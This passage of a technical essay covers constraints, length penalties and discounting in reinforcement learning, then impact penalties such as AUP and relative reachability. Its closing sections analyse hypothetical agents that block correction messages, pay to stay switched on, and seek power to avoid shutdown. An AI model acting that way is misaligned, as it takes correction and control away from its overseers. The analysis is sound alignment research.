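Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that replanning can reverse a choice even without a coin. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. An agent is allowed to spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in certain bad states, such as those where it runs an expensive machine. With 50% probability, it enters a routine that earns nothing and spends 20% of the time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a fork, where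 it can choose a routine that earns $10 a step or one that earns $20 a step.

The $20 routine spends 10% of the time in bad states. If the agent plans to choose it, the overall average is (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which exceeds the 12.5% limit, so the agent has to plan on the $10 routine. But an agent that reaches the fork and applies the limit only from that point on will choose the $20 routine. At the start, it would therefore have a reason to block the $20 routine, which is the kind of precommitment Strotz described.

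Chong and colleagues reply that the limit should change as the agent moves through the problem. The agent spends 20% of its time in bad states on the unlucky branch, so the limit at the fork must be 5% for the average to be 12.5%. They prove that with this adjustment, the original plan is still optimal at the fork and at other states the agent can reach. For the delivery robot, the allowance becomes 2 litres if the coin flip comes up for delivery and 0 if it does not, so the robot makes the delivery only in the first case. As with a hard cap, the state has to include the remaining allowance.

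This makes the agent dynamically consistent, but its choice at the fork still depends on the branch it did not take. The mathematician Alexander Shapiro proposed that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen. Chong and colleagues consider the objection legitimate and show how strange the adjusted limit can become. In their example, someone wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If they lose, 10 percentage points of the limit go unused. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, winning raises the limit by 999 times that unused amount, so the winner can squander everything without breaking it. For the same reason, a robot limited to an average of 1 litre a day could burn 1,000 litres on a day that had a one in a thousand chance of happening, provided it used nothing otherwise.

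Haviv recommends a limit that holds with certainty instead of on average. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, find that the two kinds of limit are equivalent in some classes of MDP but lead to different policies in many others. If a plan is guaranteed at the start to stay within the limit, it is still guaranteed to do so in every state the agent can reach, so the agent has no reason to change course. But in Haviv's example no plan can guarantee this, because the unlucky branch exceeds 12.5% whatever the agent does.

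Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only the consequences of decisions. If the limit covers the two routines at the fork but not the unlucky branch, the agent chooses the $20 routine both when it plans and when it reaches the fork. Designers then have to separate what the agent controls from what it does not, which is also what baselines for impact penalties are meant to do.

Repeated jobs allow a simpler solution. If the robot has ten possible deliveries and a total cap of 10 litres, it can make five and earn 50. Its average fuel use is the same as with the coin, but its choices depend only on how much fuel is left.

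### Length scores that depend on other answers

Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, uses a reference level that moves. During reinforcement learning, the team found that its language model's answers grew much longer. Accuracy improved, but training and running the model became more expensive. The team therefore samples several answers to each problem and scores the length of each one against the shortest and longest in the batch:

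$$\ell_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

A correct answer receives ℓ, and a wrong one receives ℓ or 0, whichever is lower. If every answer has the same length, they all receive 0. The team multiplies this score by a weight and adds the result to the reward for correctness. The table gives the length score of the same correct 1,000-token answer in four batches.

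| Lengths in the batch | Score of a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|
| 200, 600, 1,000 | −0.5 |
| 500, 1,000, 1,500 | 0 |
| 1,000, 1,500, 3,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0 |

The ranking of two finished answers is fairly stable. If the weight is below 2, a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, and the shorter of two correct answers always scores higher. But a model has to choose a method before it knows whether the answer will be right. Suppose one method takes 500 tokens and is correct 70% of the time, and another takes 1,000 tokens and is correct 90% of the time. With a weight of 1 and no other lengths in the batch, the short method scores 1.05 on average and the long one 0.40. If the batch also contains an answer of 5,500 tokens, the short method still averages 1.05, but the long one rises to 1.26.

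An irrelevant third answer has therefore reversed the ranking, which is menu dependence. The length formula can also give a more wasteful batch a higher total. Four correct answers of 500, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 tokens have length scores that sum to −1. If one of the 1,000-token answers grows to 10,000 tokens, the sum rises to 0.89. This does not by itself teach the model to pad its answers, because the training update compares each answer's own score with the batch average, and the longest answer has the lowest length score.

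The reference also changes as the model learns. A 500-token answer scores 0.5 when the other answers are all longer and −0.5 when they are all shorter. The penalty per token is 1 divided by the range of lengths, so it rises from 0.001 when the range is 1,000 tokens to 0.1 when the range is 10. With a fixed penalty per token, the model could stop shortening its answers once the tokens saved were worth less than the accuracy lost. Kimi Team also starts training without the length reward and later adds it at a constant weight.

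A reference level does not have to cause these problems. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes a method by Aggarwal and Welleck in which the prompt specifies how many tokens the model should use. The target is then part of the state, and an answer's score does not depend on any other answer.

### A token limit with a moving price

A newer method combines a limit on average length with a price that changes during training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a target length B and give each answer a score of

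$$r-\lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

where r is the reward for correctness. After each training batch, λ rises if the average answer was longer than B and falls if it was shorter. Szepesvári is one of the co-authors. Answers shorter than B incur no charge, because a charge on every token pushed the model towards extremely short answers and made training unstable.

The researchers tested the method on two small reasoning models and averaged the results over four sets of math problems. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they used without a length penalty.

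| Model | Training | Correct first answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | None added | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| | GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| | LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | None added | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| | GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| | LACONIC, B = 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

Both models used far fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy, but neither kept to its target in the tests. The target applied to the average over the training problems, where answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens. The test problems were different, and answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long.

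For any fixed λ, an answer's score depends only on that answer, so the batch cannot reverse a ranking as it can in Kimi k1.5, but a change in λ can. Suppose B is 2,000, and the model can use 3,000 tokens to be right 90% of the time or 1,500 tokens to be right 70% of the time. The longer method has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.5λ and the shorter one 0.7, so the longer method is better when λ is below 0.4 and worse when λ is above it. This is the same problem that retuned weights cause, but it does less harm here because one answer leaves nothing behind that a later answer could destroy, and λ has no role once training ends.

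Liu and colleagues also limit λ so that a short wrong answer never scores higher than a correct one that is over the target. With a maximum length of 4,000 and a target of 2,000, λ can be at most 1. They prove that, under idealised conditions, not penalising answers shorter than the target reduces the expected reward by at most the target length divided by the maximum length. Here that is 0.5, half of the highest possible reward, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

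### Separate discount factors

A fixed penalty per unit of resource can still lead a robot to reverse its plans if the penalty and the task reward have different discount factors. Suppose a job has a reward of 10 and a resource penalty of 6. The designers discount the reward by half for each day of delay, but don't discount the penalty because they consider a litre burned tomorrow as bad as a litre burned today. If the job is due tomorrow, it is worth 5 − 6 = −1 today, so the robot plans to refuse it. The next day, the reward is no longer discounted, so the job is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the robot does it.

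A robot that does not foresee this change of mind will give up 0.9 today to cancel the job and 3.9 tomorrow to restore it. It then does the job it would have done anyway, but has lost 4.8. A robot that does foresee the change would instead give up as much as 1 for a cancellation it could not reverse. If both parts had a discount factor of 0.5, the job would be worth 2 today and 4 tomorrow, and the robot would accept it on both days.

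*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives a similar example about procrastination. Each day an agent can play, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or work, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. It reasons the same way every day, so it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

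Pitis proves that this conflict is unavoidable under a few conditions. Each objective and the combined preference must satisfy the expected-utility axioms and be dynamically consistent. If every objective is indifferent between two plans, the combined preference must be indifferent too. The rule for combining objectives must also work for any set of objectives and give each one some influence. An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

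Consider two plans that start with the same step. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in value that the two objectives assign to what follows, w₁ and w₂ their weights, and γ₁ and γ₂ their discount factors. If γ_Σ is the discount factor of the combined preference, then

$$\gamma_{\Sigma}\,(w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2)=\gamma_1w_1\Delta_1+\gamma_2w_2\Delta_2$$

The left side discounts the combined difference, and the right side discounts each objective's difference separately. If the second objective is indifferent, Δ₂ is 0 and γ_Σ has to equal γ₁. If the first is indifferent, γ_Σ has to equal γ₂. The two sides can match in both cases only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal.

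Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the job example, the task reward has a weight of 0.5 tomorrow and the resource penalty still has a weight of 1, so the job is worth 5 − 6 = −1 on both days and the robot still refuses it tomorrow. This adds only one number per objective to the state.

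With this kind of consistency, the weight on the task reward is about 0.001 after ten days, so the robot would refuse a job worth 10 even if the resource penalty were only 0.01. A robot that started that morning would accept the same job. Pitis recognises that dynamic consistency lets an agent's preferences at the first moment determine everything it does afterwards, and argues against relying on it over a long period. One alternative is to reset the weights after a set number of steps, but the procrastinator would then play once after every reset. Another is to let the influence of old weights fade gradually, so that the procrastinator can play once and then keep working.

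The theorem doesn't apply to AUP because AUP subtracts the penalty from the task reward at each step and applies one discount factor to the result. Pitis confirms that ordinary step rewards are enough when the discount factors are equal. The auxiliary values inside AUP could have a different discount factor, as reachability does in relative reachability, but that factor would affect only the size of the penalty at each step. The agent would still discount penalties and task rewards at the same rate.

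Limits with separate discount factors also make planning harder. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's proof that with many such limits, even checking whether any policy meets them all is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it quickly in every case.

An agent with a single reward stream can also reverse its preferences if its discount rate changes with delay. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, study hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away might have a weight of 1/(1 + t). With these weights, an agent prefers $1 now to $1.10 on the next step, but prefers $1.10 after 366 steps to $1 after 365. Their method adds the elapsed time and a running total of past rewards to the state, so the agent can choose what is best under its original objective at each step.

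Moghimi and colleagues compare their time-consistent agent with a 2019 method by Fedus and colleagues, which uses hyperbolic discounting but makes the agent follow the same policy at all times. In a simple environment, the time-consistent agent learned faster and earned higher returns. They also report notable improvements on Atari video games. An agent that keeps judging its choices by its original objective should do better on that objective. The results therefore show that recording time is worth the extra complexity, but not that the agent's first preferences should override its later ones.

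The exact method works only when the task has a known end. Under hyperbolic discounting, each further step of delay eventually makes almost no difference, so the usual calculations for endless tasks fail. Moghimi and colleagues therefore apply the general discounting up to a planning horizon and then switch to a fixed policy with a constant discount factor. There is a proven bound on how much performance the agent loses this way.

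## Can an impact penalty be derived from expected utility?

An agent that does not yet know its full objective has an ordinary expected-utility reason to avoid side effects, because it may later receive a task that requires something it has damaged. If an impact penalty followed from this uncertainty alone, it would be coherent for the same reason that buying insurance is. The derivation works for a reward for preserving the agent's options, but it does not produce the absolute value in AUP, the losses-only rule in relative reachability or the stepwise baseline.

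### An objective that arrives late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe a game between a person and an assistant. The person knows the true reward function R, while the assistant knows only a probability distribution D over possible reward functions. Both can see the state of the world, but only the assistant can change it. At a random step t, the person tells the assistant what R is. The assistant cannot affect the timing and has no other way to learn about R. Once it knows R, it follows the best policy for R, so the problem is how it should act before then.

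Similarly, a taxi driver between customers does not know where the next passenger will want to go, and it helps to wait somewhere close to many likely passengers.

Turner and the other two researchers prove that the assistant should maximise a sum of two parts. Without a constant factor that affects no choice, the sum is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)+\gamma^t\,\bar V(s_t)\right]$$

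Here R̄(s) is the average reward for state s over the functions in D. V̄(s) is the average, over the same functions, of the most the assistant could earn from s if it knew the true function.

Suppose the true objective is equally likely to be opening the left box or opening the right box. The correct box is worth 10, and opening either one locks the other. If the assistant guesses, it earns 5 on average. If it waits until it knows the answer, it earns 10, ignoring discounting. Opening a box early therefore loses 5 on average, although nobody has added a penalty for opening boxes.

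Only the options matter if R̄ is the same in every state, while only R̄ matters if every state offers the same options or in the limit as the expected wait grows without bound.

This objective is an expected utility in the strict sense. An outcome consists of a history and the true reward function, and its utility is the discounted sum of the rewards that function assigns to the history. The score involves no comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so a broken vase lowers V̄ by the same amount whether the robot or a cat broke it. The formula also averages over possible results in the usual way, so the agent has no reason to prefer the lever that fills or drains the fuel tank over a coin flip between the two valves.

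### A fixed chance of disclosure on each step

Designers may know only how long they expect to take, on average, to correct the agent. The geometric distribution assumes the least beyond this average, and it gives disclosure the same probability p on every step. If the average wait is ten steps, p = 0.1. The probability is still 0.1 after thirty steps without disclosure, so the agent's best policy stays the same for as long as it waits.

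With this distribution, the assistant no longer has to reason about hidden information. It can solve an ordinary MDP with a new reward and a new discount factor:

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\bar V(s),\qquad \gamma_{\text{AUP}}=(1-p)\,\gamma$$

The discount factor is smaller because a reward on step i counts towards the first part of the sum only if the person has not yet spoken, which has probability (1 − p)ⁱ. The value V̄ of the state at step i counts only if the person speaks on that step, which has probability (1 − p)ⁱ⁻¹p. Dividing the second probability by the first gives p/(1 − p), the odds of disclosure on a given step. These odds replace the penalty weight λ because they determine how much the agent's options count relative to its present reward. The reward and the value of options also share one discount factor, which avoids the reversals that separate discount factors cause.

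Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot can gain 1.71 immediately by breaking a vase. There is a 50% chance that its true objective will be a job that needs the vase and is worth 10, and the robot gains nothing by starting that job on a guess. An intact vase is therefore worth 5 on average when the objective is disclosed.

| Chance of disclosure per step | Odds, p/(1 − p) | New discount factor | Expected loss from breaking the vase | Best choice |
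|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.891 | 0.41 | Break it |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.855 | 1.55 | Break it |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.810 | 2.37 | Keep it |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.450 | 4.09 | Keep it |

The robot becomes more careful when it expects an earlier correction. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula because he writes that λ goes to infinity as p goes to 0, when the odds actually go to 0.

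The game also better explains why the robot gives up 1.9 to protect a vase and later breaks it for 0.6. When retuning causes this, anyone who knew the schedule of weights could have predicted the loss. In the game, the robot breaks the vase because it has learned that its objective does not require one. Giving up 1.9 earlier was reasonable because it preserved an option that had an even chance of being worth 10.

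If the person will speak at a known time, the agent also has to know how much time is left. If the person is certain to speak at step 10, the robot could take a machine apart at step 2 and reassemble it by step 9 without losing any options. Its plan is still consistent as long as the state records the step number.

### An inaction term that changes nothing

The reward R′ does not look much like an impact penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore give another form that has the same best policies:

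$$R_{\text{game}}(s_i)=\bar R(s_i)-\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing})\big]-\bar V(s_i)\Big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here s_i^∅ is the state the world would be in at step i if the agent had followed a fixed policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The formula now has a task reward, a weight and a comparison with the initial inaction baseline.

The inaction term has no effect on the agent's choices. At each step it is the same number whatever the agent has done, so it adds the same total to every policy's score. The proof also works with any other fixed policy in place of doing nothing, so designers could compare the agent with a robot that smashes every vase in the building without changing the best policy.

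The agent in the game therefore preserves options for their own value rather than to match a default. After rescuing a vase from the belt, it has no incentive to put the vase back, because the vase may be useful later. It closes the front door behind it for the same reason. But if a later task might need the sushi, the agent also has a reason to take it from the customer, because the inaction term does not cancel this incentive.

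The difference in the formula can also be positive or negative, so an action that raises V̄ by 2 raises the agent's score by 2 times the odds, whereas AUP would deduct a penalty. Gains and losses for different objectives can also cancel. Suppose turning a vase into a bowl lowers the attainable value of one possible objective by 3 and raises that of an equally likely one by 3. V̄ stays the same, so the agent in the game is indifferent. Before averaging, the impact is 6 under AUP and 3 under a losses-only measure. Designers may prefer either measure, but uncertainty about the objective does not justify them.

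The stepwise baseline does not cancel as the initial one does, because it starts from the previous state, which depends on the agent's own actions. In a static world, a signed stepwise penalty can still lead to the same best policy if designers raise its weight to

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)(1-\gamma_{\text{AUP}})}$$

The weight must be larger because the stepwise penalty applies once, when the vase breaks, while the game's formula lowers the score on every later step. At p = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the weight is about 0.58, and the loss from breaking the vase is again 2.37. This equivalence fails when the world changes by itself. A stepwise penalty without forecasts doesn't count any loss that would have occurred on that step anyway, including one the agent caused earlier by leaving a door open.

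Economists have reached the same limit on what uncertainty can explain by starting from preferences and deriving the uncertainty. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who choose a set of options now, will pick one of them later, and consider every set at least as good as any of its subsets. With a further axiom, such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, relax that axiom and obtain a person who is uncertain and extremely pessimistic about future tastes. Krishna and Sadowski extend the theory to repeated decisions, using the kind of recursive equation that solves an MDP.

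In all three theories, extra options never make a person worse off. The same is true of the agent in the game, because V̄ cannot fall when more actions become available. Armstrong's robot violates this condition because it gave up reward to block moves it would never have made. No belief about its future objective, however pessimistic, can explain that behaviour, so AUP's absolute value needs a different justification.

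### A test with a correction at step 10

Turner and colleagues tested their criterion in Options and Damage, the gridworlds with the crate and the pacing person from the original AUP experiments. They compared an AUP agent that had 20 random auxiliary rewards with an agent that followed the best policy for the task reward alone. The score assumes that each agent learns its true objective at step 10:

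$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{10}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}[R(s_i)]+\gamma^{10}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s_{10})\big]\right]$$

The researchers scored both agents on objectives that neither agent saw. These were 1,000 random reward functions, an objective that gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, and the exact negative of that objective, which rewarded the side effect. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the other agent's.

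| Objectives used for scoring | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: share on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Goal reward with a penalty for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The negative of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The last two rows show the value of keeping an option open. If the true objective penalizes the side effect, the agent that has already caused it loses a great deal, since a penalty of 2 on every step forever adds up to 500 at the γ of 0.996 used here. If the true objective rewards the side effect, the AUP agent can cause it after step 10, so it misses only the first few rewards.

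AUP's designers built it to pass these two gridworlds, so the large advantages are not surprising. The random objectives are a fairer test, and AUP's results on them are mixed. In Damage, the AUP agent did better on slightly fewer than half, and the researchers do not know why the results differ between the two environments.

The researchers did not derive the penalty weight from the odds formula either. They set λ to 0.01 but also multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004, so the effective weight was 2.5. The static-world conversion gives a weight of about 1.1 for a correction expected after ten steps.

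An additional experiment makes it harder to credit the result to AUP's particular formula. The researchers removed the absolute value, so the agent's score fell when its average attainable value was higher than that of the no-op and rose when it was lower. This sign is the opposite of the one in the game. The agent still learned the same policies as the AUP agent and received the same scores, so these two gridworlds cannot show which deviation measure is right.

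The experiment supports using the score to measure side effects, since the score is low for behaviour that most people would call damaging, but it does not show that AUP solves the game. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method as a solution, and that the choice of baseline and deviation measure "remains more of an art than a science". They suggest that existing methods may work because they produce reasonable behaviour across many distributions D, which designers would find hard to specify in practice.

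### Rewarding the agent for possible future tasks

Two years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues had started from a similar idea in their future-task approach. The agent knows its current task but expects another afterwards in the same environment. Nobody resets the environment in between, so anything the agent breaks during the first task stays broken for the second.

They treat the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it ends, and a new task i begins with probability F(i). Each new task is to reach a particular goal state, and its value falls with the number of steps N_i(s) that the agent needs to get there. While the current task continues, the agent receives an extra reward of

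$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

where β is the importance of future tasks. At a terminal state, the factor of 1 − γ becomes 1 because the next task is certain to begin.

This bonus acts as a penalty for damage because damage reduces it. If every state in the room with the vase is equally likely to be the next goal, breaking the vase makes 5/11 of future tasks impossible, the same fraction as in relative reachability. A reward for being able to return to the starting state is the special case with only one possible future task.

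The difference between one future task and many matters when the current task itself requires irreversible changes. Besides rooms with a vase and a box, Krakovna's team used a puzzle in which an agent collects coins and can permanently trap boxes on the way. The coins disappear when the agent picks them up, so it can never return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode.

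| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network estimates | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward only for returning to the start cannot discourage further damage once returning is impossible. The future-task reward still can, because some of the other possible tasks involve the boxes. The neural network made more mistakes as the puzzle grew, but it avoided about two-thirds of the side effects in the largest version.

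In its basic form, the objective is an expected utility with a natural interpretation, in which the agent maximises its reward from the current task plus β times its expected reward from the next one. Turner and colleagues describe the objective as approximately a special case of their own result, with equal probability on each goal state. The interpretation is weaker in the experiments, because the researchers raised β as far as they could without making the agent give up too much of the current task, rather than setting it by how much future tasks matter.

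The basic form also gives the agent a reason to take the customer's sushi, which Krakovna's team remove by adding the reference agent that follows a baseline policy. On each future task, the real agent receives credit only once both agents have reached the goal. If the world is deterministic, and the two agents need n and n′ steps, the value of a task is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')}=\min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'})$$

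Suppose γ is 0.9 and the real agent is three steps from a goal. The task is worth 0.73 to it if the reference agent is one step away, and only 0.59 if the reference agent is five steps away. The real agent therefore loses value by falling behind the reference agent but gains nothing by getting ahead of it. Subtracting the task's value from γⁿ′, the most the agent could get, gives

$$\gamma^{n'}-\min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'})=\max(\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^n,\,0)$$

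This is the penalty in relative reachability for a single state. Since γⁿ′ does not depend on the real agent's actions, the bonus and the penalty create the same incentives.

Relative reachability with an initial inaction baseline can therefore be derived too, but one step does not come from expected utility. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next task will need the customer's dish, which will then be worth 10. Saving the dish raises the agent's expected future reward by 1, so an agent that only wanted to do well on future tasks would save it. With the reference agent in place, the agent gets no credit for saving the dish, although the chance that it will be needed is still 10%. Krakovna's team exclude this incentive because an agent does not cause what happens by default, which is a judgement about responsibility rather than uncertainty about the next task.

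The objective with the reference agent still satisfies the axioms over whole histories in a fixed environment. In a deterministic world, it also gives an ordinary MDP once the state records the step number. But the utility of a history again depends on a default, and the same history can get different scores in two buildings.

Designers could try to prevent interference through the agent's beliefs instead. A customer about to eat the dish is good evidence that people want it eaten, so a well-informed F or D might give little weight to tasks that require taking it away. This would need no reference agent, but the designers would have to supply far more knowledge about what people want. Both teams hoped to avoid supplying that knowledge by using uniform or random distributions.

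### Preserved options as power

A reward for keeping options open can also become a reward for gaining power. In the 2022 game, the two are formally almost the same. Turner and the other two researchers define an agent's power in a state as its average best value over the possible objectives, leaving out the current step's reward, which it cannot control:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

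Their main theorem can therefore be read as a trade-off between average reward and power. They acknowledge that maximising power may be a bad idea when the agent shares its environment with people, because the agent may prevent people from correcting it or wander too far away for anyone to reach.

The game leaves out this danger because the person always gets to speak and the assistant cannot affect when. If the assistant could, it would want the message sooner. In the two-box example, the agent expects 5 from guessing and 10 from knowing, so it would give up as much as 5 to learn the answer. But an agent that expects 10 if it stays on and nothing if it is switched off would give up nearly 10 to stay on.

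Designers who solve the game in advance and train an agent on R′ may lose even the agent's interest in being corrected. R′ leads to the right behaviour before disclosure only when the agent cannot influence the disclosure. R′ does not reward the agent for hearing the message. If the agent can block the message and would have to stop collecting R′ once it arrived, the agent has a reason to block it.

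An agent can tend to keep its options open even without a special bonus for doing so. Turner proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The proof uses a symmetry argument. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus some further states. For any reward function that makes left best, swapping the rewards of the left side and its copy gives one that makes right best. The extra states can only increase the number of reward functions that favour right. Shutdown leads to a single final state, so staying on usually leaves more options, and a bonus for V̄ strengthens the incentive to stay on.

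AUP's absolute value is partly a response to this problem. Turner and colleagues chose it so that escaping a shutdown would incur a penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still gives much the same reason in 2026, that penalising gains helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Designers who want an agent to accept correction therefore have good reason to penalise gains, even though uncertainty about the objective cannot justify doing so. This penalty serves a separate aim, that the agent should not become more powerful even when more power would help it to serve people's eventual goals.

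*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the related problem that AUP and the future-task approach both protect the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. A robot that locks a cupboard and keeps the key can still reach everything inside, so its V̄ barely changes, but the owner can no longer get in. The paper instead begins with a constraint on harm to the people affected and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that constraint.
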